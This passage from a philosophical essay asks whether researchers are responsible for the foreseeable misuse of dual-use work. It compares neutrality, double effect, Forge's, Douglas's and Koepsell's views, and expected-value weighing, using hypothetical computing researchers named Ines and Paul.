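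Pitt defended the thesis again in a chapter of Robson and Tsou's anthology *Technology Ethics* (2023), which also contains an opposing chapter by the philosopher David Morrow. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, compare the two and side with Pitt, partly because he assigns responsibility to the users, societies and institutions that choose, deploy and regulate a technology. They worry that concentrating on designers would excuse these others. The worry is reasonable, since a police force that tracks demonstrators should not be able to blame its software.

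Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, make a subtler case that values stay in people. They discuss the Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system, which was designed to protect Israeli lives. Suppose it stops every missile for a time, and then Hamas finds a tactic that gets through. The code hasn't changed, so if it had contained the value of protecting lives, it is hard to say what happened to that value. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that people attribute values to artefacts because of their effects. However, they don't use this to excuse designers. They think values do belong to "sociotechnical systems", which combine artefacts with the people who design, run and use them. A programmer could therefore write neutral code and still be part of a system that has values.

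Pitt's argument is weak where it defines a value as an endorsement. Only people can endorse things, so on this definition a bridge trivially has no values. Miller objects that this risks assuming the conclusion, and Heyndels adds that a value is what people endorse, such as fairness, not the act of endorsing it. Heyndels also thinks that Pitt looks for the wrong kind of evidence. A complete list of a hammer's physical properties would not reveal whether it was good or broken, because that depends on its function. Historians and social scientists routinely discover functions. If they find out why a city put spikes on its benches, and see that homeless people no longer sleep there, they have learned something about the values the benches serve.

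On Heyndels's account, an artefact embodies a value when its original purpose and most of its later uses deserve the same moral judgement. Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so one clear case refutes him, and the spiked bench seems to be one. Heyndels also mentions an HP camera that in 2009 could follow a white woman's face but not a black man's. The camera's buyers did nothing wrong with it, so their choices can't explain what was bad about it.

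Ines's method differs from the spiked bench because she made it for a good purpose and other people use it in different ways. A critic of Ines therefore has to argue more specifically that the design makes some uses easier than others. Morrow makes this kind of argument, saying that technologies change behaviour by adding or removing obstacles between people and their goals. An essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, applies the point to guns, which may not kill anyone by themselves but make people much more likely to die in a particular way. Santa Clara University has published a similar argument that owning a gun doesn't compel anyone to kill but can incline them to act in certain ways.

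*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) points out that hardly anyone except Pitt thinks the dispute is about whether values are literally inside objects. It sensibly requires critics of neutrality to show instead that a design gives good reason to expect effects of a certain moral kind. The spiked bench easily meets this standard. Ines's code gives a mixed result because it makes it easier both to search a mountainside and to watch a crowded square.

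A technology with both good and bad effects is not necessarily neutral. An essay on the website of OEB, a conference on digital learning, argues that calling nuclear energy dual use is an empirical assessment, not an ethical one. It compares dual use to an object that looks at rest because forces are pulling it in different directions, often unequally. If a hundred security services want to watch crowds for every rescue team that wants to find hikers, Ines's code will have lopsided effects even though nothing in it favours surveillance. In *The dangerous myth of 'neutral' technology*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that even the term "dual use" subtly implies neutrality. It need not, as long as nobody takes it to mean that a technology serves both ends equally.

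The case for neutrality is stronger for knowledge than for artefacts. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) considers the argument that results in theoretical computer science are mathematics and therefore value-free. One such result is that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The paper responds that some theory has ethical content. Differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person, grew out of an ethical concern, and there are theorems about what fair algorithms can and cannot achieve. These examples show that ethical concerns can lead mathematicians to study particular questions, but not that the truth of a theorem depends on anyone's values.

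But besides learning a truth about images, Ines wrote a working program and gave it to everyone. *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2024) argues that designing any technology is a moral act, and that the neutrality thesis tends to hide this. One can accept this argument and still agree with Pitt that objects are neutral. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to a man who has just threatened to stab his brother does wrong, although the knife is as neutral as any other. Supplying a neutral object is not necessarily a neutral act, so the thesis could be true without settling whether the maker is responsible.

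### Whether people answer only for what they intend

The straight rule is the principle that people are responsible only for what they intend. In *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, Forge takes the name from the Oxford philosopher John Mackie. Forge rejects the rule, but says two other Oxford philosophers, Peter Strawson and John Austin, were among those who accepted it.

The rule is attractive because people explain their actions by their intentions. Forge imagines a physicist who works on reprocessing nuclear fuel. She would say she does it to make better fuel rods and get rid of hazardous waste. Making bombs is not one of her reasons, so it seems odd to treat a bomb as something she did. The rule also lets researchers know the limits of their responsibility in advance. Ines can be fairly sure of what she is trying to achieve, but the consequences of her paper will continue for decades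 and depend on people she will never meet.

The straight rule excuses too much. Suppose a man drives through a village at night without headlights and kills a cyclist he didn't intend to hit. Under the rule, he is not responsible for the death. A defender of the rule can reply that he is still responsible for driving without lights, which he did intend. But driving without lights is wrong because it endangers people the driver doesn't intend to hit. If the danger counts when we judge his intended act, it must also count when we judge Ines's. She intended to publish, and whether publishing was careless depends on the danger she could see. A defender can keep the rule strict and excuse the driver, or relax it and lose the automatic excuse for Ines.

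Intentions still matter. A researcher who publishes the same code to help a government hunt dissidents acts worse than Ines does. Defenders of makers therefore need a principle that gives intention some weight, but not all of it.

### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect, the best-known principle of this kind, holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even if it would be wrong to intend it. It goes back to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who believed that a private person may never kill intentionally and so had to explain how killing in self-defence could be allowed. He answered that fending off an attacker has two effects, saving the defender's life and killing the attacker, and that the defender may foresee the second while intending only the first.

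Suzanne Uniacke, a philosopher who wrote a chapter on the doctrine in the same volume as Forge's, gives its four traditional conditions:

1. Considered apart from its effects, the act is good or neutral.
2. The agent does not intend the harm.
3. The good comes straight from the act, and the harm is not the means to it.
4. The good is valuable enough to make up for the harm.

In Uniacke's example, a driver's brakes fail on a hill. If she continues straight, she will hit oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing. If she swerves left, she may kill a pedestrian who has stepped off the kerb. Under the doctrine she may swerve. She can check her intention by asking whether her aim would still be fulfilled if the pedestrian escaped, and it would. She may not use the pedestrian as a human shield to save the same number of people, because the harm to him would then be her means of saving them.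 Philosophers who judge acts only by their outcomes think this distinction makes no difference.

Ines easily meets the first condition, because publishing a method is an ordinary part of scientific work and is not wrong in itself. It would be different if she had trained her program on pictures from cameras hidden in people's homes.

She also meets the second condition. Her plan would have succeeded completely even if no police force had ever used her code. This would not be true of a competitor whose only income came from security services using his program to follow dissidents.

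The third condition is that the good must not come about through the harm. Ines meets this one too, because rescue teams find hikers by using the code, and the tracking of demonstrators contributes nothing to that. A security researcher would fail it if he released a program for breaking into company networks in the hope that a wave of thefts would force companies to repair their networks, because the repairs would then come about through the thefts. He can meet it if he expects companies to read his paper and make the repairs before any thief acts.

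The fourth condition is much harder for Ines, because it depends on how many lost hikers the code will save, how many people may go to prison because of it, and how likely each outcome is. Uniacke explains that the driver may swerve to save a larger number of people but not to save a dog. The good must be important enough to warrant causing the harm, but Ines doesn't have to find the course of action with the best overall outcome. An act that meets all four conditions is permissible, not obligatory.

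Fuller statements of the doctrine add two considerations. A certain bad effect should weigh more than a probable one, which helps Ines's case. But the agent should also obtain the good effect without the bad one if she can. A driver who has to swerve must at least try to warn the pedestrian. Likewise, Ines should consider whether she could send the code to mountain-rescue services and publish only a general description. Uniacke allows that cost and risk affect what one can reasonably demand of an agent. But if the restricted release would reach nearly all the rescue teams, convenience is a poor reason to post the code for everyone.

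Ines's good intentions therefore satisfy the second and third conditions, as almost any researcher's would in a case of dual use. The remaining dispute is about the harm she foresaw and what she did to avoid it, both of which the straight rule was supposed to make irrelevant.

### Why dual use is not a standard case of double effect

Uniacke argues that dual-use dilemmas are not standard cases of double effect, despite their similar structure. In a standard case, such as that of the driver who can see the pedestrian, the agent foresees the bad effect as certain or highly probable, and it usually follows directly and unavoidably from what she does. A researcher often can't tell how probable misuse is, partly because it depends on another person's decision. Uniacke sets aside the more superficial difference that a researcher has much more time to think than the driver. Doctors and military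 planners also use the doctrine, and they often have time.

The doctrine can still apply when another person is involved. Uniacke changes the driving example so that the car hits the pedestrian only because someone else jostles him into its path, and she sees no reason in principle why the doctrine could not apply. This still leaves open when one person must treat another's wrongdoing as an effect of her own act, and the answer matters more for Ines than any of the four conditions.

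### Whether another person's choice breaks the chain

An intervening agent is a person whose own free choice stands between the researcher's act and the harm. Many people feel, with good reason, that such a choice breaks the chain of responsibility. A police chief who orders the arrest of demonstrators could have done otherwise, unlike a rock rolling down a hill. Someone who traces the arrests back through the chief to the researcher ignores that the decision was his.

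The argument also protects innocent people from blackmail. In Uniacke's example, the Gestapo threatens to torture or kill a hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. The person who refuses foresees the harm to the hostage, but the Gestapo alone inflicts it. If that harm counted as something the silent person did, any sufficiently cruel threat could make it wrong to protect the family.

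Uniacke argues that this case differs importantly from dual use because staying silent doesn't give the Gestapo the means to hurt the hostage, whereas publishing research gives others the means to misuse it. She finds a closer parallel in a bartender who takes due care but will almost certainly, sooner or later, serve someone who drives drunk and injures another person. The customer chooses to drive, but the bartender still supplied the drink. The parallel isn't exact, because tending bar is a long-term activity rather than a single act.

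The intervening-agent argument is harder to defend when the supplier knows what the wrongdoer plans to do. A man who buys a kitchen knife to stab his brother makes a free, deliberate and wicked choice, yet few people would excuse a shopkeeper who heard the threat and sold him the knife anyway. One person's free wrongful choice therefore does not always relieve another of responsibility. Defenders of Ines can rightly answer that the shopkeeper knew what this customer was planning, while Ines knows of no such person. That difference is important, but the answer concedes that her ignorance protects her, and that the police chief's freedom would not be enough to do so if she knew his plans.

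Uniacke proposes a test that fits these cases. A person is responsible for what someone else does if, when she acts, she can reasonably foresee it and she provides the means or the opportunity. These conditions are enough for responsibility, though Uniacke leaves open whether a person can be responsible in other ways. "Responsible" here means that the person must take the harm into account when deciding what to do, can be called on to answer for it, and bears some blame if she has no justification or excuse. The bartender can be responsible in this sense without being as guilty as the drunk driver.

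The shopkeeper who heard the threat meets both parts of the test, because he provides the means and has reason to foresee the harm. The person who defies the Gestapo foresees the harm but doesn't provide the means, and a shopkeeper who sells a knife to an ordinary cook provides the means but has no reason to foresee a stabbing. Ines provides the means. Like the bartender, who can't name the future drunk driver, she can't name anyone who will misuse the code. Her responsibility therefore depends on whether she could reasonably foresee that someone *would* use it to do harm, not just that someone could.

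Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows how the test works in computing. Tay learned from messages sent to it on Twitter. Trolls organised to teach it abuse, and in less than a day it was publishing racist, sexist and antisemitic messages and Microsoft had shut it down. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that the racism was in a system that included the trolls, not in the code. They criticise Wolf and colleagues (2017), who argued that developers of software that learns from the public have extra responsibilities to consider what it may learn. Both positions can be correct. The trolls acted freely and maliciously, but Microsoft gave the public a program that would repeat what strangers taught it, and it's hard to believe that nobody at the company could have foreseen the abuse.

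Uniacke thinks that someone who has supplied the means of a wrong has a stronger duty to prevent it than a bystander does. She also recognises a strong, though not absolute, duty not to supply such means. She believes the doctrine of double effect can bring out these points in a case of dual use, along with the moral importance of intention and the need to justify a harm that one foresees. She then asks whether the doctrine is needed to see them. It probably isn't, since her test for responsibility doesn't mention intention. The doctrine is still a useful correction to people who appeal to it loosely, because not intending a harm satisfies only one of its four conditions.

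### Whether responsibility would damage inquiry

Some defenders of this view appeal to freedom of inquiry. Researchers can't list every use of a result in advance, so if they had to answer for other people's misuse, cautious ones would abandon useful subjects or keep their findings to themselves. The loss would be hard to notice, because nobody counts the lost hikers who would have been found with an unpublished method. According to the essay published by IEET, which also sets out the critics' case, the neutrality thesis "gives great succour to inventors and engineers". It seems to absolve them of the ill effects of their work, and it suggests a general policy of free and open innovation that leaves the consequences to users. Some people add that a rival would soon have published the same thing, though this is a factual claim rather than an argument about freedom.

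Controls on research can go too far. A Norwegian professor received a prison sentence over a laboratory electron microscope, equipment that universities use all over the world. A government that wants to track its citizens is also a poor judge of which papers on surveillance are too dangerous to publish.

This is a strong argument against censorship and broad criminal liability, but a weaker one about moral responsibility. Even if Ines is free to publish, she still has to decide whether she should, just as a journalist has to decide whether to print a frightened witness's home address. Freedom to release a product also does not entitle its makers to pass every consequence on to the public. *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* calls it irresponsible to test driverless cars and chatbots on people to see what happens, while small print shifts all the responsibility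 to the users.

Ball suspects that the neutrality thesis is popular because it suits researchers who want to work on "technically sweet" problems, as Robert Oppenheimer called the atom bomb, without worrying about the ethics. This may explain why people believe the thesis, but it doesn't show that the thesis is false. The objections to the arguments for neutrality are stronger.

### The verdict on Ines and Paul

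On this view, Ines is not responsible when police use her method to find and arrest demonstrators. She made the tool for rescue teams, and the police decided for themselves how to use it. Even a strict defender would blame her if she had wanted the arrests. Given the shopkeeper case, most defenders should also accept an exception for known wrongdoers. If an officer of a secret police force asks Ines how the code could work better on crowds at night, and she helps him, she can no longer say that a stranger misused her research.

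The same reasoning clears Paul of blame for building the database, since he built it to pay refunds and other people later found new uses for it. But it is hard to say who misused it. The transport official who searches for fare-dodgers is doing her job, and the police officer who asks about a suspected thief has a legitimate reason. The intervening-agent argument transfers responsibility to someone who freely makes a wrongful choice, and in a long series of small extensions there may be no single person who does. A defender of the view can at best follow Pitt and hold the city responsible as an institution.

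Paul's position changes if he still maintains the database when the transport office wants to look for fare-dodgers, and he writes the search at his manager's request. He intends that search, and no one else's choice comes between his work and the new use of the records, so he is responsible for it even under the straight rule.

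## The view that researchers answer for the misuse they could foresee

Under the straight rule, Ines would be innocent even if she had foreseen the arrests, as long as she didn't want them. Forge thinks people don't judge one another this way. His wide view, which he developed in his 2008 book *The Responsible Scientist* and later applied to dual use, holds that scientists are responsible for what they intend, what they foresee and what they should have foreseen. Two other philosophers, Heather Douglas and David Koepsell, also think that researchers answer for some misuse they never wanted, but they give different reasons and ask different things of them.

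### Why scientists have a duty to look ahead

Forge starts with the example of a railway guard, who must check that everyone is on the train and the doors are closed before he signals to the driver. If he overlooks a disabled passenger who needs more time, and she falls, he is responsible for her injury because his job gives him a forward-looking responsibility, a duty to take care. A commuter who also overlooked her is not responsible, although one would hope for his help. Forge concludes that certain failures to notice or to act count against a person only if they had a duty to look out for the harm.

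He argues that all scientists have such a duty because science affects people profoundly, and not always for the better. He includes those who call their work pure, since no scientist after the Second World War can reasonably believe that research could never affect anyone. He uses "scientist" broadly enough to cover Ines.

The comparison with the guard is open to question, because his job required him to check the doors, whereas Ines's university hired her to teach and publish. Forge answers that people whose work has such far-reaching effects can fairly be expected to take special care. Many scientific bodies now accept something similar. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* quotes a 2005 statement on biosecurity in which the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, told scientists always to consider the reasonably foreseeable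 consequences of their activities. Academies in more than 60 countries endorsed the statement.

A defender of the straight rule could try to count foreseen harms as intended. Forge's nuclear-fuel physicist could add to her stated reasons that she knows the fuel might go into weapons and doesn't care. The bomb would then be part of what she chose. Forge thinks this doesn't go far enough, because it still excuses a physicist who never thought about bombs. If she had a duty to think about them, her ignorance is a fault. Here he departs from Aristotle's account of responsibility.

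The duty has limits, since nobody could have asked Newton to foresee every application of gravitation. But Forge thinks that physicists working on uranium in 1939 could see where their results might lead. Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir report in their review of his book that he also points to patents, which scientists can obtain only by predicting applications. Grant applicants routinely list the good uses of their work, and Forge sees no reason why they couldn't list the bad ones too.

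### Forge's two tiers

Forge takes his account of what scientists owe people from the moral philosopher Bernard Gert. Gert distinguishes moral rules, which forbid harming others, from moral ideals, which encourage people to prevent harm. He draws this distinction because he thinks morality should be impartial, and a person can avoid harming anyone but can help only some people. People need to justify breaking a rule, but not falling short of an ideal.

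For scientists, the first tier is therefore a duty to avoid research that can cause harm. The second tier encourages research that prevents harm, such as much medical research or work that breaks down racial stereotypes.

Dual-use research falls under both tiers, and Forge puts the burden of proof on the researcher. He argues that she should reason as if the bad use were her project's main purpose, and cite the good use as a reason not to abandon it. Only a good use that prevents harm, such as disposing of nuclear waste or finding lost hikers, can offset the bad one. If Ines had developed the same method to help film studios count extras, Forge would treat that use as neutral, and she could not cite it.

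Forge gives research itself no special value. He thinks people may investigate whatever they like as long as it harms nobody. He considers a project to uncover a pathogen's structure. The work might lead to a cure, but it might also help someone make the disease more virulent. He thinks the project can go ahead if its benefits justify the risk, but the scientists should control the results tightly and share them with trusted colleagues instead of publishing them. He expects many researchers to find this unwelcome.

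### The means principle

A rule against harming does not obviously apply to people who only make things. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, Forge imagines a weapons researcher who protests that she spends her days on experiments and calculations, and that not even a laboratory animal gets hurt. He agrees that she harms no one directly, so he adds the means principle, under which it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm unless the harm is justified. In his book, he uses this principle to hold an artefact's designer responsible for harm done with it.

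The principle is especially demanding for designs, because they outlast the reasons for making them. Mikhail Kalashnikov invented his assault rifle to protect the Soviet Union, and in old age he was distressed to see it used against peaceful people. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), Forge argues that nobody should design weapons, because no designer can know that all the uses of a weapon will be justified. He thinks Soviet factories were right to supply T-34 tanks against the German invasion, but after the war the Soviet Union used other tanks of the same design against the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian uprising of 1956.

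Ines's code is more like the design of a tank than a tank itself, because it doesn't wear out, anyone can copy it for free, and it will still work under future governments.

### Recklessness and negligence

Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, reaches a similar conclusion without giving scientists a special duty. She relies on two ordinary faults, recklessness and negligence, as the philosopher Joel Feinberg defined them. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, and a negligent person creates one unknowingly but should have known better. Suppose a landowner burns the brush off a field in a dry summer and the fire spreads to a neighbour's land. He was negligent if he never thought about controlling it, and reckless if he knew the danger and went ahead anyway.

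Both faults depend on the risk being unreasonable. A driver may be justified in speeding through a city to get an injured person to hospital, but not in doing it for fun. The usual test of negligence is what a reasonable person would have foreseen in the same position. Douglas thinks this test is easier to apply to scientists than to most people, because they work in close communities and constantly discuss the implications of their results. To judge Ines, one could ask whether other image recognition specialists would have thought of surveillance.

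Douglas argues mainly against the idea that the search for truth releases scientists from these ordinary duties. In 1947 the physicist Percy Bridgman called artificial limits on the subject matter of science "unthinkable". Douglas replies that people do not value truth above everything else. For example, parents would not hand over their children for chemical tests, even though controlled human experiments might be the only way to fully understand what some substances do to the body.

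A professional role can reduce a person's general duties, but only if someone else takes them over. A defence lawyer may keep quiet about a client's past crimes because the legal system gives others the job of uncovering them. Nobody takes over these duties for scientists, and Douglas doubts that anyone could. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and destroy all human life, a question an outsider would hardly have known to ask. Hans Bethe worked out that it could not. The example is better evidence about accidents than about misuse, though, because a physicist's training helps much more in predicting a chain reaction than in predicting what a police chief will do.

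Douglas (2011), in *The Dark Side of Science*, limits responsibility for unintended effects to those that are "readily foreseeable in specific detail". By this standard, she says, the scientists at Los Alamos were responsible for the atomic bomb, but Einstein was not, even though the bomb used his equation relating mass and energy.

### Koepsell's duty of restraint

Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, attacks what he calls the "scientific firewall", the belief that scientists may investigate anything and that only engineers and politicians are responsible for the applications. He draws a comparison with the history of medical experiments. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine by trying to infect a child with the disease. The vaccine saved millions of lives, but no ethics committee would allow such a test today. Committees now protect research subjects under principles of respect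 for persons, beneficence and justice. Koepsell wants scientists to apply these principles to everyone their research might affect, which in extreme cases means all of humanity.

This can give researchers a duty not to pursue a question at all, even in basic science. One of Koepsell's examples is ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches and ends almost all life on Earth. Another is smallpox. After its eradication in the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen stocks, and some scientists argued against destroying them. Koepsell thinks these scientists can't escape moral judgement, because without the stocks nobody would need to fear the virus today.

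Researchers often justify such work by saying that someone will do it eventually. Koepsell calls this the "eventual" fallacy, since it would justify every investigation, however deadly. He offers a rough test instead. A scientist may proceed only if

L + P > R

where L is the likelihood that others will independently discover and use the thing, P is the potential benefit of investigating it now, and R is the risk. For ice-nine he sets L at 99, P at 0 and R at 100, so the research is wrong. For smallpox today he sets them at 70, 10 and 90, and the answer is the same. But if good evidence emerged that a terrorist group had the virus, L might rise to 85 and the research would become permissible.

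The test is too crude to settle a close case. It adds a probability to a benefit and compares the total with a risk, although the three have no common unit. It also gives L too much weight. If rivals were certain to make ice-nine, a benefit of 1 would permit the research, even though the research would protect almost nobody. That comes close to the fallacy Koepsell set out to expose. His test is more useful as a list of things to consider before starting research.

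He sees restraint as a personal duty and doesn't want governments to police inquiry. He does propose that funders require some education in ethics. The duty doesn't limit what scientists may think about, so a chemist may wonder whether ice-nine is possible but should not try to make it. Scientists who release something dangerous through recklessness or negligence could still face blame, and even legal liability, afterwards.

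### Where the three differ

Forge bases the duty to look ahead on the scientist's role, while Douglas bases it on what everyone owes to everyone else. In her view, the power of science makes the duty more urgent but doesn't create it. The difference matters for a hobbyist who posts code like Ines's without considering who might use it. Forge would first have to show that the hobbyist has a scientist's role. Douglas can call the hobbyist negligent without showing this, although she would expect Ines to foresee more.

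They also disagree about what can justify a risk. Forge counts only the prevention of harm. Douglas counts knowledge and quality of life as well, and she expects the vast majority of research programmes to continue, some of them with changes. Koepsell is mainly concerned with catastrophes, and with research whose only or most likely application is harmful. He calls the dual-use debate "a bit of a red herring", since almost anything has both good and bad uses. The duty he proposes is therefore the most drastic of the three where it applies, but it does not apply to most computer scientists.

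### Whether it condemns general-purpose computing

Almost any advance in computing will help somebody do harm. Jai Galliott, a specialist in military ethics, objects that Forge's reasoning, applied consistently, would lead us to reject technological society. He points out that cars kill people, and that governments respond by regulating cars and drivers but don't forbid anyone to design a new model.

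Forge replies that the only purpose for which a designer is always responsible is an artefact's primary purpose, which is what she designed it to do. A rifle is designed to kill, but a truck is designed to haul goods, so the truck's designer is not responsible if a terrorist drives it into a crowd. This argument protects the makers of spreadsheets and operating systems, but it protects Ines less well because her case falls between the rifle and the truck. Police who track demonstrators use her program to find people in images, as she designed it to do, whereas the terrorist doesn't need the truck's ability to haul goods.

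Under the wide view, a designer's responsibility for uses outside the primary purpose still depends on what the designer foresaw or should have foreseen. Douglas's requirement of specific detail is a reasonable limit on that responsibility. Someone who finds a faster way to train image classifiers of every kind is in a position like Einstein's. He can be sure that some criminal or dictator will benefit, but he can't say how, so he has nothing particular to guard against. The limit does not exempt computing as a whole. The University of Waterloo's *When should innovation take an ethical pause* mentions work at the frontiers of encryption among the fields that raise such concerns, but adds that Douglas and her colleagues do not want to slow innovation with cumbersome structures.

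Forge's rule that only prevented harm can offset a bad use is harder to defend. Suppose an engineer invents a better way to compress video and can foresee in some detail that governments will use it to store more street-camera footage. The main benefit is that millions of people can watch films on slow connections, which prevents hardly any harm. Forge could say that the added risk is too small to matter. But if it is large enough to matter, his rule forbids her to count the films as an offsetting benefit, and few people would accept that the viewers' pleasure counts for nothing. One can drop this rule and keep the rest of the wide view, as Douglas in effect does.

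### Whether it asks too much of one person

A researcher has limited time, little knowledge of police work and no control over her readers. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) observes that no single actor can oversee how knowledge will be used once it moves to new settings. Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir complain that Forge considers the scientist in isolation from the competition for resources, pressure to meet objectives and concealed information that shape real research. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* argues that bias and limited knowledge make scientists prone to mistakes when they weigh the risks of their own projects against the benefits.

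The best reply is that the view requires reasonable care, not perfect foresight. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* describes a "deliberative burden" on a researcher who faces a dual-use problem, who may not simply ignore it. She can assess the likely uses of her work, or look for a way to prevent misuse while keeping the good uses. If she lacks the expertise, she can ask people who have it. Douglas welcomes advice from ethicists, social scientists and the public, but warns that scientists would lose their freedom if they handed over the whole burden, because overseers would have to follow a project at every stage and have the power to change it.

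Forge's account is also less demanding than it looks, because it never blames anyone for failing to prevent harm. Under this account, Ines does nothing wrong if she withholds her method and hikers die who would have been saved by it. Galliott finds this odd, and thinks that capable designers can have a positive duty to build safer weapons. The objection is serious, because if Ines is responsible for every arrest she could have foreseen but for none of these deaths, she has a reason to suppress almost anything risky.

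### Whether providing the means is as grave as harming

Arresting a peaceful demonstrator is worse than publishing the code that made the arrest easier. Forge accepts that providing the means to harm is different from harming, and that a prohibition on providing the means needs its own argument. His argument is strongest for weapons, whose only function is to harm, and weaker for dual-use research, which also provides the means to do good.

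He is also inconsistent about how much of the harm a designer answers for. He denies that Paul Mauser, who designed a German army rifle in 1898, was responsible for the massacres that German units committed with it in the Soviet Union after 1941. He says a designer answers for particular killings only if she had reason to expect her weapon to be used in that conflict. But later in the same exchange with Galliott, he writes that Kalashnikov, who could not have known how his rifle would be used in East Germany in 1953, is still among those responsible. The first statement fits the wide view better because it ties responsibility to what the designer could foresee.

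The view claims only that a person who provides the means to a foreseeable harm must have a good reason, so the two wrongs need not be equally grave. Forge believes that responsibility has no degrees but blame does. Douglas likewise says in Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* that anyone who released an engineered virus would be the most blameworthy, but the scientists who developed the knowledge might share the blame if the misuse was easy to foresee.

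### What the view requires of Ines and Paul

Ines can foresee the misuse without knowing which police force will use her code. Any specialist in her field could tell her that her program will work on street cameras too, and that some governments use such cameras against their opponents. She was negligent if she posted the code without considering this, and if she did consider it, she was reckless unless the benefit made the risk reasonable.

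Saving hikers is a strong justification even by Forge's standard, so the researcher may do the work. Forge would have her give the code to rescue services and trusted colleagues, and keep it off the open internet. Douglas would let her publish if the good she expected outweighed a risk that she had taken reasonable steps to reduce. Koepsell's duty of restraint probably doesn't apply, since her method is not catastrophic and its most likely use may well be good. If she publishes carelessly and the arrests follow, she shares the blame, though the police deserve much more of it.

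Paul is more to blame on this view than on the straight rule. A database that records where named people travel is obviously useful to anyone who wants to follow them, and a careful engineer would have asked how long the city needed to keep the records. If a month was enough to settle every refund, and Paul kept the records for years because nobody told him to delete them, he was negligent. Forge's offsetting rule counts especially against him, because a refund for a late bus prevents very little harm. Paul can say in mitigation that he was an employee and that his managers set the requirements. According to Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir, Forge accepts that a role in an organisation reduces blame to a degree but does not remove responsibility. He says a scientist in such a job has "dual loyalties", to be both a good employee and a good citizen.

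If Paul leaves before the police ask for anything, he still answers for how he built the database, because resigning doesn't change what he should have foreseen. It is less clear whether he must keep trying to prevent its misuse. A retired guard no longer has to check the doors. Forge treats preventing harm as an ideal, so he would praise Paul for objecting but not blame him for staying silent. He gives the elderly Kalashnikov advice of this kind, suggesting that he tell young scientists his story and urge them not to design weapons in peacetime.

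Other writers expect more. Bird, in *Socially Responsible Science Is More than "Good Science"*, says that scientists have a responsibility to oppose the misuse of research findings. Douglas's account also suggests a lasting duty, because it never depended on holding a job. A landowner who sells his field while the brush is still burning should at least call the fire brigade. Paul no longer has access to the records, so he can't delete them or refuse a request. But he may be one of the few people who know that the refunds never required more than a month of data, and he could tell the city council so with little effort.

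## The view that expected benefits and harms should be weighed

Forge would not blame Ines if she withheld her method and hikers died whom it could have saved. People who think benefits and harms should be weighed count those deaths as heavily as any her method might cause. They think she should choose the option with the best balance of good and bad results. Because she can't know the results in advance, she has to use expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

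The philosopher Thomas Douglas (not Heather Douglas, who wrote about recklessness and negligence) examines this approach in detail in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* (2013), a chapter in the same volume as Forge's and Uniacke's. He describes a simple version of the approach, goes through six objections, and asks how much of it would survive if each objection were sound. He doesn't claim that the approach is correct.

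### What counts as a dual-use problem

Thomas Douglas imagines a scientist in 2030 who finds a cheap way to make synthetic viruses on outdated laboratory machines. Publishing the method could bring new treatments to poor countries. But every major terrorist group also has access to these machines, and one group could use the method to make smallpox that resists vaccines. He calls this kind of quandary a dual-use problem and says that it arises when four conditions hold:

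1. Someone must choose between two or more options that will influence the production or spread of a piece of knowledge or a technology.
2. People could use it in both good and bad ways.
3. There is a trade-off, because any option that makes the good use more likely also makes the bad use more likely.
4. Given this trade-off and any other moral considerations, it is unclear which option is right.

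This definition covers journal editors and ministers as well as scientists. It also allows for considerations unrelated to how people use the result, such as a promise to a colleague or respect for free speech.

The definition allows for more than two options because people often overlook some. A scientist may think she must publish everything or nothing, when she could publish part of her work or restrict who receives it. Nicholas Evans (2018) similarly argues in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* that American funding rules for research that creates dangerous viruses fail to address how different experiments can promote the same values. Comparing a risky experiment only with doing nothing can therefore favour the experiment when a safer one would have been better than both.

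### The procedure and a worked example

Thomas Douglas's procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the possible outcomes of each option.
2. Identify the possible states of the world, each of which is a combination of these outcomes.
3. Assess the value and the probability of each state.
4. Use these figures to calculate the expected value of each option.
5. Choose the option with the highest expected value.

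He first applies it to a coin toss that pays $10 for heads and costs $5 for tails. The expected value of taking the bet is 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $5 = $2.50. The value of declining is $0, so the procedure favours taking the bet.

His main example is a simplified version of a real controversy over bird flu. A scientist is deciding whether to investigate how a flu virus could become able to spread through the air between people. If she goes ahead, there is a 0.5 chance that the knowledge will lead to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 0.05 chance that terrorists will use it in an attack that kills 100,000 people. He assumes that each event can happen only once, that nobody else will make the discovery, and that nothing matters except the number of lives saved and lost. The project could lead to four states of the world:

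| State | Value in lives | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 5,000 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | −100,000 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | −95,000 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0 |

The last column adds up to −2,500, so the project has an expected loss of 2,500 lives. Abstaining has an expected value of 0, and the scientist should therefore abstain, even though there is a 95 per cent chance that no attack would follow from the project.

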